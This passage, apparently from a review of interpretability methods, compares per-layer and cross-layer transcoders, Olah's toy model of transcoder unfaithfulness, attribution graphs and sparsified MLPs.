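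The steering results are good evidence that the verb features affect Gemma's output, so a graph without them is incomplete. But the results don't show that the loss function caused the omission, because the two transcoders came from different teams and this one may simply have missed a feature. The researchers also acknowledge that, without a known circuit to compare against, the cross-layer account could still be right.

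They suggest penalising each decoder vector separately, so that two writes incur about the same penalty as two features. They had not tested this, but another reader reported that trying it on Qwen 3 made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. A second suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, although features could still skip steps within those five layers.

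Per-layer transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a model that computes the absolute value of each input separately, as $\text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. The transcoders normally recovered these two features for each input. But when one data point, with its first three entries equal to 1 and the rest 0, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that detected that point and produced the whole answer for it. Using one active feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favoured memorising the point even though the model treats it like any other.

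Olah fixed the toy example by also training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian. On the repeated point, each output should depend only on its own input, but the memorised feature makes each output depend on all three inputs. He presents the result as preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition adds small slopes that may not reflect real features. He also notes that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the model if it must match the model after every step. Cross-layer transcoders loosen that limit, because an early feature can predict the result of several steps at once.

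The perturbation tests don't clearly favour per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller error one layer after a change, but for the largest dictionaries their error then grew slightly faster. The similarity in direction was about the same for both. Open-source tools now make it practical for a researcher who cares about intermediate steps to build both graphs and test any step that appears in only one.

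### What circuit tracing gave up

The Fudan team had split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. The March 2025 graphs left out this step, and Kamath and colleagues restored it four months later.

Circuit tracing also gave up circuits for a whole task, along with the faithfulness tests that Marks and colleagues ran on them. The replacement and completeness scores are computed from the graph, without a faithfulness test on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the small diagrams in their case studies because they omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for "this is a math problem".

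An attribution graph is built from one prompt, so it can include a feature that is equally active on both prompts of a pair, which would score zero in the Pythia circuits. Working from one prompt also spares the researcher from building a dataset and choosing a metric. However, a graph for one prompt can't show which parts of a mechanism apply more widely. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to an execution trace because it can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not how the model adds any two numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, while transcoder graphs of the same task show lookup features for particular combinations of digits.

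Combining graphs from several prompts is difficult because the features are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even more specialised features. Grouping features into supernodes helps on one prompt, but people do this by hand, and the next prompt may activate different members of the group.

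The third loss is the original MLP, which Jacobian SAEs and circuits of neurons both keep. Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with neurons, setting weak neuron activity to zero, and found the neurons substantially worse on every measure. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) also kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, but they trained a single linear map to correct the output. On Gemma 3 4B, this kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately.

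Many transcoder features were also close copies of single neurons, with similar input and output directions. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity. They tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, and their slopes matched the MLP's. The other features did neither reliably, which makes it less certain that they correspond to anything the MLP computes.

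The transcoders added concepts that neurons lack. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron's almost never did. Few transcoder features in early layers were copies of neurons, and neurons were harder to interpret at moderate activity than at their peaks. Replacing the MLPs therefore seems most useful in early layers and for narrow concepts, and hardest to justify in late layers, where many features copy neurons.
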